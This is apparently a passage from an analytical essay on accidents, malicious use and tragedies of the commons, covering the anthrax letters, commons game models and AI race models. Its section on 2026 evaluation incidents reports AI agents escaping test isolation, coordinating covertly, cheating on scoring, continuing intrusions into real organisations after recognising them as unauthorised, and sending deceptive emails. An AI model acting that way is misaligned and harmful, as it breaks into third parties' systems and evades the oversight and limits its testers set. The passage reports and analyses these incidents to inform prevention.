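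The FBI spent 600,000 hours on the investigation and conducted more than 10,000 interviews. In February 2010 the Department of Justice concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had acted alone, and it closed the case. Ivins maintained his innocence until his suicide in 2008 (Good Morning America, 2011), so no jury heard the evidence.

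The FBI had asked the council to review the science. The council agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax and that nobody had genetically engineered it. The FBI also believed that the anthrax had been grown from the contents of a flask in Ivins's laboratory. The council found that the genetic results were consistent with this but did not prove it, because some of the shared mutations could have arisen independently. Somebody would also have had to grow new spores from the flask's contents, and the council found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill that took. It estimated that the work would have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months.

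The council therefore concluded that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. It did not review the rest of the FBI's case and took no position on Ivins's guilt. Its reservations mean that the scientific evidence was weaker than the Department of Justice had claimed, but they do not implicate anyone else.

Sending the anthrax letters was malicious use, whoever did it. The usual remedies are to screen the people who handle dangerous organisms and to deter misuse by catching those responsible, and this case shows the limits of both. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a trusted insider whose job was to protect Americans from anthrax. Deterrence depends on a reasonable prospect of getting caught, and investigators took years to identify a suspect.

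The attack was deliberate, but if the spores came from Fort Detrick, the institute had also lost control of its material without noticing. Better inventories and a rule against working alone might have prevented this, even if the managers did not know that a colleague was dangerous. The same measures would catch an honest mistake, such as sending a live sample to the wrong address.

The structural question is why so many people could have done it. The Ames strain came from a cow that died in Texas in 1981. The army institute received it, and laboratories around the world later obtained it for research. Each laboratory could have a good reason to want the strain, since defences against anthrax are hard to test without anthrax. Refusing one request would have made little difference to the total risk.

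Even if very few people would ever carry out a biological attack, the chance that somebody does grows with the number who have access to dangerous pathogens. A government that responds to an attack by funding many more biodefence laboratories may therefore make another one more likely. This could increase the expected harm, unless the research reduces the damage from an attack by enough to compensate.

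The attack still looks much more malicious than structural by the replacement test, because most people in the attacker's position would not have posted anthrax, and nothing about working in biodefence required it. But limiting the number of people with access would reduce the risk even if the FBI had the wrong man or the wrong laboratory, whereas screening at Fort Detrick would not.

### AI agents under test, 2026

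In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, so it ran them without many of the safeguards in its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or, in most cases, to each other. They got past both restrictions, shared what they found on an improvised message board, and searched other organisations' systems for the answers to their test.

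Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not, so the intrusion into Hugging Face gained them no points.

OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. In a post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents were involved in the unauthorised communication. He adds that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the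 scoring program accept it.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own tests. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that in six of those runs, Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a contractor's test environment mistakenly had a live connection. The contractor, Irregular, tests models for several developers, and similar disclosures followed.

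| Developer | What its models entered | Who ran the test | Why the models had internet access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and other outside systems | OpenAI | They got past the isolation |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Irregular | Mistake in the set-up |
| OpenAI | A real website | Irregular | Mistake in the set-up |
| Meta | One organisation | Irregular | Mistake in the set-up |
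| Google | Three companies | Irregular | Mistake in the set-up |
| OpenAI and another developer | Outside accounts and services | UK AI Security Institute | The institute allowed it |

Google's cases happened in May, but the public learned of them only in September. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google thought it didn't need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended and its model had stopped in each case.

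No one at these companies wanted to break into anyone's systems, so this was not malicious use in the ordinary sense, but the agents sometimes behaved like intruders. Some of OpenAI's agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and continued anyway, while others refused to take part. The practical remedy is to design tests on the assumption that an agent may try to escape, and to monitor it as one would an intruder. OpenAI also warns that people could deliberately use comparable models for attacks, which is a reason to control access to them.

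The cases are different kinds of accident. In the Google DeepMind paper's terms, the Hugging Face intrusion was mostly misalignment, because OpenAI found that training had reinforced similar cheating. Anthropic calls its own cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because it had given its models false information. This explanation fits only some of the runs. In four of the six, the model eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on, though in two of these it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Another model wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. Only the newest model stopped after concluding that its target was real.

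The engineering remedies are fairly clear. Anthropic says that checking the connections beforehand and watching the logs would have helped, and that clear limits in the instructions would probably have prevented the problem. OpenAI says its existing monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, but nobody had switched it on for these tests. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, and found that they could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

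There were also organisational failures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. One team saw an agent using the message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related fault in July did not know how significant this was. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked how companies authorise tests with reduced safeguards. That question seems a sensible place to start, because removing a model's safeguards leaves the test environment as the main protection for everyone outside.

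### Competition, a shared supplier or a common weakness

Similar incidents happened at four rival companies within a few months, and a structural reading has to explain why. The companies may have neglected precautions because they were racing each other. They also used the same contractor, and their models may share a tendency to pursue a task beyond its proper limits.

The developers' use of the same contractor, Irregular, does much to explain why several of them had incidents. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to a single test scenario, in which the contractor had invented a company name that turned out to match a real web address. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. If the chance were exactly one in 10,000, a developer that ran 20,000 simulations would have an 86% chance of at least one incident.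 Several customers could easily have had one even if none of them was unusually careless.

Irregular goes too far when it says these were not materially separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. Different models entered different organisations, and each developer could have checked the environment itself. Irregular's mistake also doesn't explain the Hugging Face incident, which involved OpenAI's own test.

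The British cases are further evidence of a common weakness. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI reports 19 events in which models exceeded the limits of a test at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Two involved an OpenAI model and the rest involved another developer's. The institute had told the agents which simulated networks to attack, but not how they were allowed to use the internet. The Record reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 sent deceptive emails to real software developers during the institute's tests. Neither a company in the AI race nor Irregular ran these tests. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of other incidents at all the major AI companies.

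However, Google's model and Anthropic's newest model both stopped. If better training explains this, a single developer can reduce the weakness, and it is less structural than it first appears. Anthropic warns that its three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

The evidence that competition played a part is mostly circumstantial. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which leaves little time to look for mistakes. A race to release models could explain such deadlines, but so could habit or the cost of the work, and Irregular does not attribute its mistake to lack of time. None of the developers' reports describes anyone skipping a check because of a rival. OpenAI later paused some of its training, which shows that it could accept a delay, at least after a public embarrassment.

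Better evidence could separate these explanations:

- **Competition:** Internal messages would show who set the deadlines, which checks staff proposed, and why managers rejected them. It would also help to know whether mistakes were more common just before a release.
- **The shared supplier:** Developers could compare how often models leave the test in Irregular's environments and in other people's. Anthropic found intrusions only in Irregular's, but its report does not say how many runs elsewhere had an open connection, so we cannot calculate the two rates.
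- **A common weakness:** Researchers could put every developer's models into the same sealed simulation, add increasingly strong signs that a target is real, and count how many stop. If models from all developers carried on at similar rates, the contractor could not be the main explanation.

Outsiders would need more access than they have had so far. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. The earliest warning signs came in May and June, so their inquiry can explain how the agents behaved but not why the company failed to react sooner. METR wants independent researchers to conduct or at least review investigations into the causes of serious incidents, and this case is a good argument for that.

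On the present evidence, the contractor's mistake best explains why four developers had such similar cases, and a common weakness in the models best explains why the problem also appeared elsewhere. Competition may have made both worse, but nobody has shown that it did.

### When remedies conflict

Using more than one category helps investigators find causes they would otherwise miss, but the remedies can conflict. A military laboratory has reasons to keep its work secret from enemies, yet doctors in Sverdlovsk needed to know what had escaped. Sharing the Ames strain helped researchers develop defences but also gave more people the means to attack.

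AI companies face a similar choice about how much to disclose. A full account of an intrusion helps other developers repair the same fault, but it could help criminals and expose the victims. To protect the affected organisations, Anthropic at first planned to release only one lightly redacted transcript, and said it would work to make more available later. It was also discussing a review in which METR would have access to all the transcripts. Punishing a company for an incident might make its rivals more careful, or it might discourage them from looking for their own incidents. Anthropic found its cases by searching old records. Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing and the third had not yet responded, so the intrusions might have remained unknown without the search.

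Governments could reduce this conflict by requiring every developer to report such incidents confidentially to the same investigator. No company would then suffer alone for what it found in its records, and the investigator could warn other developers without publishing instructions for an attack. Penalties could fall mainly on companies that hide an incident or ignore a known danger.

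## What makes a tragedy of the commons?

In a tragedy of the commons, each user of a shared resource gains by taking more of it, but they all end up worse off than if they had all held back. The problem is structural because one user who holds back alone achieves very little. The ecologist Garrett Hardin introduced the phrase in 1968 with a story about a pasture. The reasoning is much older, and critics have shown that the story leaves out something important.

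### The herdsmen and their forerunners

Hardin (1968), in *Tragedy of the Commons*, imagines a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal receives everything it sells for, which Hardin counts as a gain of nearly 1. The animal also makes the overgrazing worse, but all the herdsmen share that harm, so the one who added it loses only a fraction of 1. He therefore adds the animal and then another, and everyone else reasons the same way. Hardin concludes that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

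His figures are too rough to prove this. If an extra animal adds 1 to its owner's wealth and costs the whole group 1, the group breaks even. There is a tragedy only if the group loses more than the owner gains, and how bad it is depends on when the herdsmen stop adding animals.

Hardin credited the argument to William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford economist who published two lectures on population in 1833. In an encyclopedia entry for Econlib, Hardin quotes the question Lloyd was trying to answer: "Why are the cattle on a common so puny and stunted?" Lloyd compared a common with a private field. If a farmer adds cattle to his own fully stocked field, they eat grass that his other cattle would have eaten, so he gains nothing. On a common, most of the grass they eat would have gone to his neighbours' cattle, so he gains by adding them.

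People who worked with fisheries reached the same idea independently. *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'* (Karpoff, 2021) quotes a 1919 report by two US government biologists on salmon canning in Alaska. They wrote that whatever fish a canner spared for spawning, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans."

The Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon turned this into a theory in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954). He had surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island in 1951, according to Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2023), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*. He found that landings had not risen in years, although the numbers of traps and fishermen had grown substantially. He argued that somebody deciding whether to start fishing looks at the average catch, because that is what she can expect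 to get. She ignores that other people would otherwise have caught some of her fish. Newcomers therefore keep arriving until the average catch only just covers the cost of fishing, and the surplus the fishery could have yielded disappears.

Gordon also gave common pasture as an example, 14 years before Hardin's essay. Hardin did not cite him, but Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that Gordon and another economist, Anthony Scott, usually get the credit for the conventional theory of the commons.

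Hardin was writing about population. He regarded the earth as the pasture, and he argued that in a welfare state parents bear only part of the cost of a large family. He thought appeals to conscience would fail, because people who ignored them would have more children and pass on their attitude. He wanted "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", including an end to the freedom to decide how many children to have. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello report in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years* (2019) that this purpose was largely forgotten as economists adopted the phrase. The logic of the pasture doesn't depend on Hardin's views about population. Japan's population has since begun to shrink without coercive limits on births.

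### Five herders on one pasture

A simple model shows how large the loss can be. Suppose each animal on a shared pasture is worth 120 minus the total number grazing there, and costs nothing to keep. With 50 animals, each is worth 70. Every additional animal reduces the value of each of the others by 1, because they have less to eat.

If *N* animals graze, they are worth *N* × (120 − *N*) altogether. Because the two factors always add up to 120, their product is largest when they are equal. The best total is therefore 60 animals, each worth 60, for a combined value of 3,600. Five herders who kept 12 animals each would each have animals worth 720.

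Suppose one of the five considers adding a thirteenth animal. It would be worth 59, and each of his other 12 animals would lose 1, so he would gain 47. The other four herders own 48 animals and would lose 48. The group would lose 1 overall, but he has a strong reason to go ahead.

To find out where this stops, suppose that the other herders keep *M* animals in total. A herder who keeps *k* animals then has *k* × (120 − *M* − *k*). The two numbers in this product add up to 120 − *M*, so his best choice is half of that:

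*k* = (120 − *M*) / 2

If *n* herders each keep *k* animals, then for any one herder, the others have *M* = (*n* − 1)*k* animals in total. Substituting this gives 2*k* = 120 − (*n* − 1)*k*, so (*n* + 1)*k* = 120. Each herder keeps 120/(*n* + 1) animals, and the total is 120*n*/(*n* + 1).

With five herders, each keeps 20 animals and the total is 100. Each animal is worth 20, so the herds are worth 2,000 and each herder has 400 instead of 720. This is an equilibrium, because no herder can do better by changing the size of his own herd. A twenty-first animal would be worth 19 but would reduce the total value of his other animals by 20.

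| Herders | Animals in total | Value of each animal | Total value | Each herder gets | Each would get with restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 80 | 40 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 400 | 720 |
| 11 | 110 | 10 | 1,100 | 100 | 327 |
| 59 | 118 | 2 | 236 | 4 | 61 |

A single owner wastes none of the possible value, two herders waste 11%, and 59 herders waste 93%. As the number of herders grows, the total approaches 120 animals, at which point the animals would be worth nothing. This is Gordon's result for a fishery that anyone can enter. If each animal cost 20 to keep, new herders would stop joining when an animal was worth 20, and everyone would just break even. Gordon used this reasoning to explain why fishermen were not wealthy although the sea was so rich.

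The model also reproduces Lloyd's comparison. If five owners divide the pasture into equal fenced fields, each will keep 12 animals, because all the damage from a thirteenth would fall on his own herd. If they share the pasture without fences, each will keep 20.

The herders in the model stop adding animals at some point, whereas Hardin wrote that each man must increase his herd "without limit". Hardin counted the herder's own share of the damage, but he overlooked that this share grows with the size of the herd. But the model assumes that the grass recovers fully every year. On a real pasture, overgrazing can erode the soil, so next year's animals are worth less even if there are few of them.

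Karpoff argues that the loss of value is a tragedy even when the resource is not physically exhausted, and that Hardin was wrong to concentrate on exhaustion. For example, Hardin explains in his encyclopedia entry that governments often limit the fishing season or the total catch, and that fishermen respond by buying more boats and equipment to catch the fish quickly. Such a limit may save the fish while the fishermen spend what they could have earned on unnecessary boats.

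### The conditions for a tragedy

Four conditions have to hold before sharing leads to this result:

- **One person's use leaves less for others.** Early American frontiersmen could kill as much game as they wanted, according to Hardin, because the animals multiplied fast enough to replace what they took.
- **It is hard to keep people out.** Carpenter (1998), in *Sustainability and Common-pool Resources*, defines a common-pool resource as one so large that excluding potential users is costly.
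- **Each user bears only part of the cost.** The thirteenth animal costs the other herders 48, and its owner ignores this.
- **No rule binds the users.** There may be a rule on paper, but it has to affect what people actually do.

The model shows why the conditions matter, because restraint is risky when outsiders can take advantage of it. If the five herders agree to keep 12 animals each but cannot exclude a sixth herder, the newcomer's best choice is 30 animals, which lowers the value of each animal from 60 to 30. The newcomer earns 900 and the original five earn 360 each, less than the 400 each they would have earned with no agreement and no newcomer.

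Changing who bears the cost can also prevent the tragedy. If the five herders had to pay a charge of 48 for each animal, a herder who added a thirteenth would gain 59 but pay 48 and lose 12 through damage to his own herd. He would lose 1 overall, just as the group does. Hardin proposed such taxes and laws for pollution, which he described as a tragedy of the commons in reverse. A factory puts waste into a river instead of taking something out, but its share of the damage may still be smaller than the cost of cleaning the waste.

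A tragedy of the commons does not require many users. Karpoff points out that two are enough to waste some of a resource's value, as the table also shows. Hardin blamed pressure from a growing population, but Karpoff thinks the fundamental problem is that nobody has the right to exclude others. The number of users still affects how bad the outcome is, and it may affect how people treat each other. Hardin reported that in colonies of the Hutterites, a religious community in the northwestern United States, shame could keep members from taking too much or working too little until a colony approached 150 people. The herders in the model feel no shame, so the model probably exaggerates the danger in a small community.

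### Similar games with different remedies

People often use "tragedy of the commons" for any situation in which a group fails to cooperate. Several games fit that description, and a remedy for one can be useless in another. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is what herder A gets and the second is what herder B gets.

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects, each of whom does better by informing on the other. The pasture becomes a prisoner's dilemma if there are only two herders and each must choose between 30 and 40 animals:

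| | B keeps 30 | B keeps 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps 30** | 1,800, 1,800 | 1,500, 2,000 |
| **A keeps 40** | 2,000, 1,500 | 1,600, 1,600 |

Each herder does better with 40 animals whatever the other does, so neither has an incentive to honor an unenforced promise to keep only 30. A herder can gain at most 200 by keeping 40 instead of 30, so a fine of more than 200 for keeping 40 would solve the problem.

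A real commons usually has more than two users, newcomers may arrive, and people decide how much to take instead of choosing between two options. Each user's best choice also depends on what the others do. In the larger model, when the other four herders keep 48 animals in total, the fifth does best with 36, but when they keep 80, he does best with 20. So if some herders cut back, the others have a reason to expand, which undoes part of the benefit.

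A public good, such as national defence or a radio signal, benefits people whether or not they pay for it, and one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else. Suppose each herder can spend 6 on hunting wolves, and every 6 spent saves each of them animals worth 4:

| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| **A does not pay** | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

The incentives are the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, since each herder prefers not to pay, whatever the other does. Here, however, the herders provide too little instead of taking too much. A third herder would do no harm by paying nothing and would help everybody by paying, so it makes no sense to keep people out. The usual remedy is a compulsory contribution such as a tax. Defending the earth against asteroids is a public good in this sense, although Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the neglect of such protection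 a tragedy of the commons. Frischmann and colleagues complain that economists have used the phrase as a synonym for every kind of free riding.

The assurance game, which came up earlier in connection with hidden missiles, is more hopeful. Suppose that the grass grows much better if nobody uses it before June:

| | B waits | B grazes early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 2, 7 |
| **A grazes early** | 7, 2 | 5, 5 |

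If A expects B to wait, A earns 10 by waiting and only 7 by grazing early. If A expects B to graze early, A should do the same. With these numbers, each herder will wait if he thinks the other is more than 50% likely to wait. They need good reasons to trust each other, such as a promise and a clear view of each other's animals, but they don't need the threat of a fine.

Chicken is the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Suppose the pasture can survive one oversized herd, but two would destroy it:

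| | B holds back | B overstocks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 9 |
| **A overstocks** | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |

Each herder wants to overstock if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other overstocks. A can therefore gain by buying extra animals first and making sure that B knows it. If both try this at once, they lose everything. A rule that lets them overstock in alternate years would give each an average of 6, and neither would gain by breaking it, because a herder who overstocked out of turn would ruin himself as well as the other.

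The same news can have opposite effects in these games. Suppose A learns that B has definitely decided to take more. In the assurance game, A should take more too, so publicising bad behaviour can spread it. In chicken, A should hold back, and in the prisoner's dilemma the news makes no difference because A was going to take more anyway. It can be hard to tell which game people are playing, because it depends on how much damage they expect. Two herders who think overgrazing will only make their animals thinner may be playing a different game from two who think it will kill the grass for good.

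### Open access and commons with rules

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom accepted that people overuse a resource under Hardin's assumptions. Frischmann and colleagues quote her as saying that researchers had repeatedly produced the tragedy in laboratories, where participants made decisions independently and anonymously. But she denied that those assumptions describe most commons. Hardin's pasture was open access, meaning anyone could use it, and his herdsmen never talked to each other or agreed on anything. A commons, in the older sense, belongs to a particular group with its own rules.

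Others had made this distinction before Ostrom's best-known work. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop (1975) argued that common property had served people well since prehistoric times, and that economists had confused it with unrestricted access. *Correcting the Whimsies of US Fisheries Policy*, published in *Choices*, faults Gordon for the same confusion, because the "common property" in his title was the absence of property.

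Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) includes the Swiss village of Törbel among its cases. She relied mostly on other people's fieldwork, and *Commons and peasant studies* calls the anthropologist Robert Netting's research on such pastures a cornerstone of the book. Netting found that written rules had governed the villagers' summer pastures since 1483. Outsiders could not send animals there, each member could graze only a certain number, and everyone had to help with yearly maintenance. Swissinfo reports that the rules also covered the forest and the water channels. Women from elsewhere could become villagers by marriage, but the priest always remained an outsider.

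Törbel's pasture was as easy to overgraze as any other, but the village avoided the tragedy by controlling who could use it and how heavily. The annual work also dealt with a public goods problem, since everybody benefits from a well-kept pasture but would rather leave the work to others. The villagers managed this without dividing the land into private plots or having a distant government regulate it, the two solutions Hardin had recognised.

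The case refutes the idea that shared land must be ruined, but it is weaker evidence against the model, which assumes that no rule binds the users. Törbel's rules are a good example of mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon. The setting was also unusually favourable, because the population was small and stable and could recognise strangers. Institutions that survive for five centuries are easier to study than those that collapsed, so we cannot infer from a collection of long-lived commons how often such arrangements fail. But Haller and others show that Törbel was not an isolated exception, since Swiss commoners' organisations have managed alpine pastures and forests for several centuries.

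Historians have made a similar criticism of Lloyd's account of the English commons. Frischmann and colleagues note that people in medieval England managed commons successfully for a very long time. Some villages limited each herdsman to a fixed number of animals, a practice called stinting. By Lloyd's time, enclosure had already replaced much of this system with private fields. The starved cattle he described may have been real, but sharing was not necessarily the cause, since the old rules could have weakened or disappeared.

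Hardin's encyclopedia entry has a more recent example. Satellite photographs from 1974 showed a dark patch of 390 square miles in northern Africa. Investigators found that it was a fenced private ranch with plenty of grass, while the land outside, which was open to nomads and their herds, was devastated. Hardin attributed the difference to ownership. However, the ranchers also grazed a different fifth of their land each year, which gave the grass four years to recover. A village with shared land could have done the same if it could keep other herds out.

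Hardin eventually accepted part of the criticism. *Uncommon Tragedy*, an article in a socialist magazine, reports that in 1988 he told New Scientist his title should have been "The tragedy of the unmanaged commons". In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) called the omission of "unmanaged" his weightiest mistake and admitted that he and Lloyd had analysed only some commons. He now thought a managed commons could work or fail, but he still considered ruin inevitable without management.

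*Uncommon Tragedy* goes too far in arguing that this concession makes Hardin's theory irrelevant because commons are normally managed. Village pastures may usually have rules, but nobody owns the atmosphere, and for most of history anyone could put as much smoke into it as they liked.

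## How can competing developers produce a risk that none of them chooses?

For AI developers, the nearest equivalents to the shared pasture in the tragedy of the commons are safety from a disaster that would affect them all, time for safety research to catch up, and the public's trust. It is not obvious that developers share anything like a pasture, because they own or rent their computers and keep many of their methods secret.

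The most important shared resource here is safety from a common disaster. A company that releases a dangerous system makes everybody less safe, including its most careful rivals, and nobody can avoid the risk. Because the company adds danger rather than using up a resource, it is more like Hardin's factory, which puts waste into a river, than his herdsmen, who overgraze a shared pasture. Overgrazing also shows early, because the animals get thinner, while a company that takes a one in a hundred chance of disaster will usually see no damage and may conclude that there was no danger. Hardin's herdsmen harmed only each other, whereas most victims of a technological catastrophe would not be developers.

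In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse this idea with two firms whose capabilities grow while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The firm that is ahead sets the frontier. If the danger depends only on the frontier, a firm that lags behind uses up none of the time available for safety research, whereas every herd on a common pasture eats some of the grass. A leader that pauses saves time only until a rival overtakes it.

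Public trust most resembles a shared pasture when people cannot tell the companies apart. All of them may then lose customers after a scandal at one, although only that one saved money by being careless. If people can tell them apart, a careful company may even gain from a rival's scandal. Trust can also recover, and losing it is not in itself a catastrophe and might even reduce the danger by leading governments to intervene. Most formal models therefore focus on the shared disaster.

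### Five firms and a safeguard

Suppose that each of five firms can save 10 by leaving out a safeguard, and that each omission adds 100 of expected harm. Every firm bears 5% of that harm, and people outside the industry bear the other 75%. A firm that skips the safeguard saves 10 and suffers 5 from its own omission. It gains 5 whatever the others do, because it bears its share of the harm they cause either way. But if all five skip the safeguard, the expected harm is 500 and each firm bears 25, which leaves each firm 15 worse off than if all had kept it.

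This can happen even if the firms do not compete for the same customers. Each firm only has to ignore the loss of 20 that its omission causes the other four firms and the loss of 75 that it causes everyone else.

The result depends on the numbers. Let *g* be the saving, *h* the harm that each omission adds, *a* the share of the harm that each firm bears, and *n* the number of firms. Skipping pays for a single firm if *g* is greater than *ah*. The firms all lose by skipping together if *g* is less than *nah*. A tragedy among the firms requires both:

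*ah* < *g* < *nah*

In the example, the saving has to be between 5 and 25.

| Saving for each firm | What the firms do | Result for each firm | Result for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Keep the safeguard | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Skip it | −15 | −375 |
| 30 | Skip it | +5 | −375 |

If skipping the safeguard saves 30, the firms profit even when all of them skip it, and only outsiders lose. This is an externality, but not a tragedy of the commons among developers. Society as a whole loses from skipping whenever the saving is below 100.

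The difference affects who has a reason to solve the problem. Firms that save 10 should welcome a rule that binds all of them, since it would raise each firm's result from −15 to 0. Firms that save 30 should lobby against the same rule. Bearing a smaller share of the harm has a similar effect to saving more. If each firm bore only 1% of the harm, a saving of 10 would leave it with a profit of 5, while outsiders lost 475. Developers can therefore end a tragedy of the commons by agreement, but if they bear too little of the harm to want one, somebody else has to make them stop.

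*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, draws on Dawes's work on social dilemmas and lists five conditions for such a tragedy. Two of them match the limits just derived: each actor does better by defecting, and all do worse if everyone defects. The other three are that there are several independent actors, that their choices harm each other, and that agreements are hard to enforce. Dasdan argues that AI development meets all five. The claim that developers themselves would lose is hard to check, because it requires estimates of the danger, the gains from speed and the developers' own exposure.

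The example also simplifies by adding up the harms, although a disaster that destroys everything can happen only once. Suppose each omission creates an independent 10% chance of a disaster that causes a loss of 1,000, of which each firm bears 50. If four firms have already skipped the safeguard, the chance of disaster is 34%. A fifth omission raises it to 41%, which adds about 3.3 to the fifth firm's expected loss, compared with 5 if the other firms had all kept the safeguard. If skipping saved a firm 4, each firm would keep the safeguard if it expected the others to, and skip it if it expected them to skip. This would be an assurance game.

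### When the prize goes to the winner

The five firms save money, but none of them gains by beating the others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, in which the only reward comes from winning. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *m* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

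A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

In an example with five teams, *m* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. This is plausible because a team may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. If all five choose total safety, each has a 20% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

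If one team reduces its safety level to 0.9, its chance of winning rises from 20% to 30%. It now has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, but its expected payoff still rises by 0.02, to 0.62. The expected payoff of each of the other four teams falls to about 0.57, a combined loss of 0.11. The herdsman who added a thirteenth animal to the shared pasture faced the same kind of choice.

The others have the same incentive, so the cuts continue. To find out where they stop, suppose that all the teams have the same safety level *s* and one of them lowers it by a tiny amount *x*. Its chance of winning rises by *x*/*m*. Winning is worth *e* more than losing to a rival, but only if the AI works, so the benefit is *x* × *se*/*m*. On the other side, the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now more dangerous by *x*. This costs it *x*/*n*. The teams stop cutting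 when the benefit equals the cost:

*se*/*m* = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = *m*/(*ne*)

Since safety cannot exceed 1, the equilibrium level is the smaller of 1 and *m*/(*ne*). For the five teams it is 1/(5 × 0.5) = 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, compared with 0.6 under full safety.

Adding more teams increases the risk. With the same enmity and range of capability, two teams would take every precaution, three would have a 33% chance of disaster, and ten would have an 80% chance. Each additional team lowers everyone's chance of winning, so a team has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do, while the advantage it gains from cutting corners stays the same.

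If *e* is 0, there is no danger, however many teams there are. Everyone then gets 1 if any team succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, so no team has a reason to gamble. The danger in this model therefore comes entirely from wanting to beat rivals, whereas the five firms created a danger without caring about their rivals. Friendlier relations would reduce the danger in the race, but they would not stop firms from skipping a safeguard to save money unless the firms also started to care about each other's losses.

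The range *m*, which measures how much skill counts compared with recklessness, also matters. If *m* were 2.5 or more, the five teams would be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that funders should favour technical approaches in which skipping precautions brings little advantage, but they doubt that anybody can change this advantage much, since it depends largely on the technology.

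### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas for five teams with *e* = 0.5.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster, *m* = 1 | Chance of disaster, *m* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 60% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 72% | 17% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 33% |

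A team that knows only its own capability takes greater risks the weaker it is, because it expects to lose otherwise. With *m* = 1, a team whose capability is 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.3, while a team at 0.3 chooses only 0.1. When skill matters more (a higher *m*), a weak team is unlikely to win, so its risk-taking is less likely to cause a disaster. Adding competitors can then lower the risk of disaster instead of raising it. With *m* = 5, that risk is about 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

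When every team's capability is public, a smaller lead makes the race more dangerous. The leader lowers its safety just enough to make the second team give up. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the second team would have to lower its own safety to 0.2 to catch up. It would then succeed with a probability of only 0.2, which equals its expected payoff from letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). A leader ahead by 0.5 or more could choose total safety and still win.

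The model by Armstrong and colleagues does not show that AI companies should keep everything secret. It leaves out trust and agreements between teams, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes both harder to achieve. The model also concerns information about capabilities. Information about danger has a different effect, because a team that learned its precautions were weaker than it thought would have a new reason to slow down.

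### Does a greater danger deter developers?

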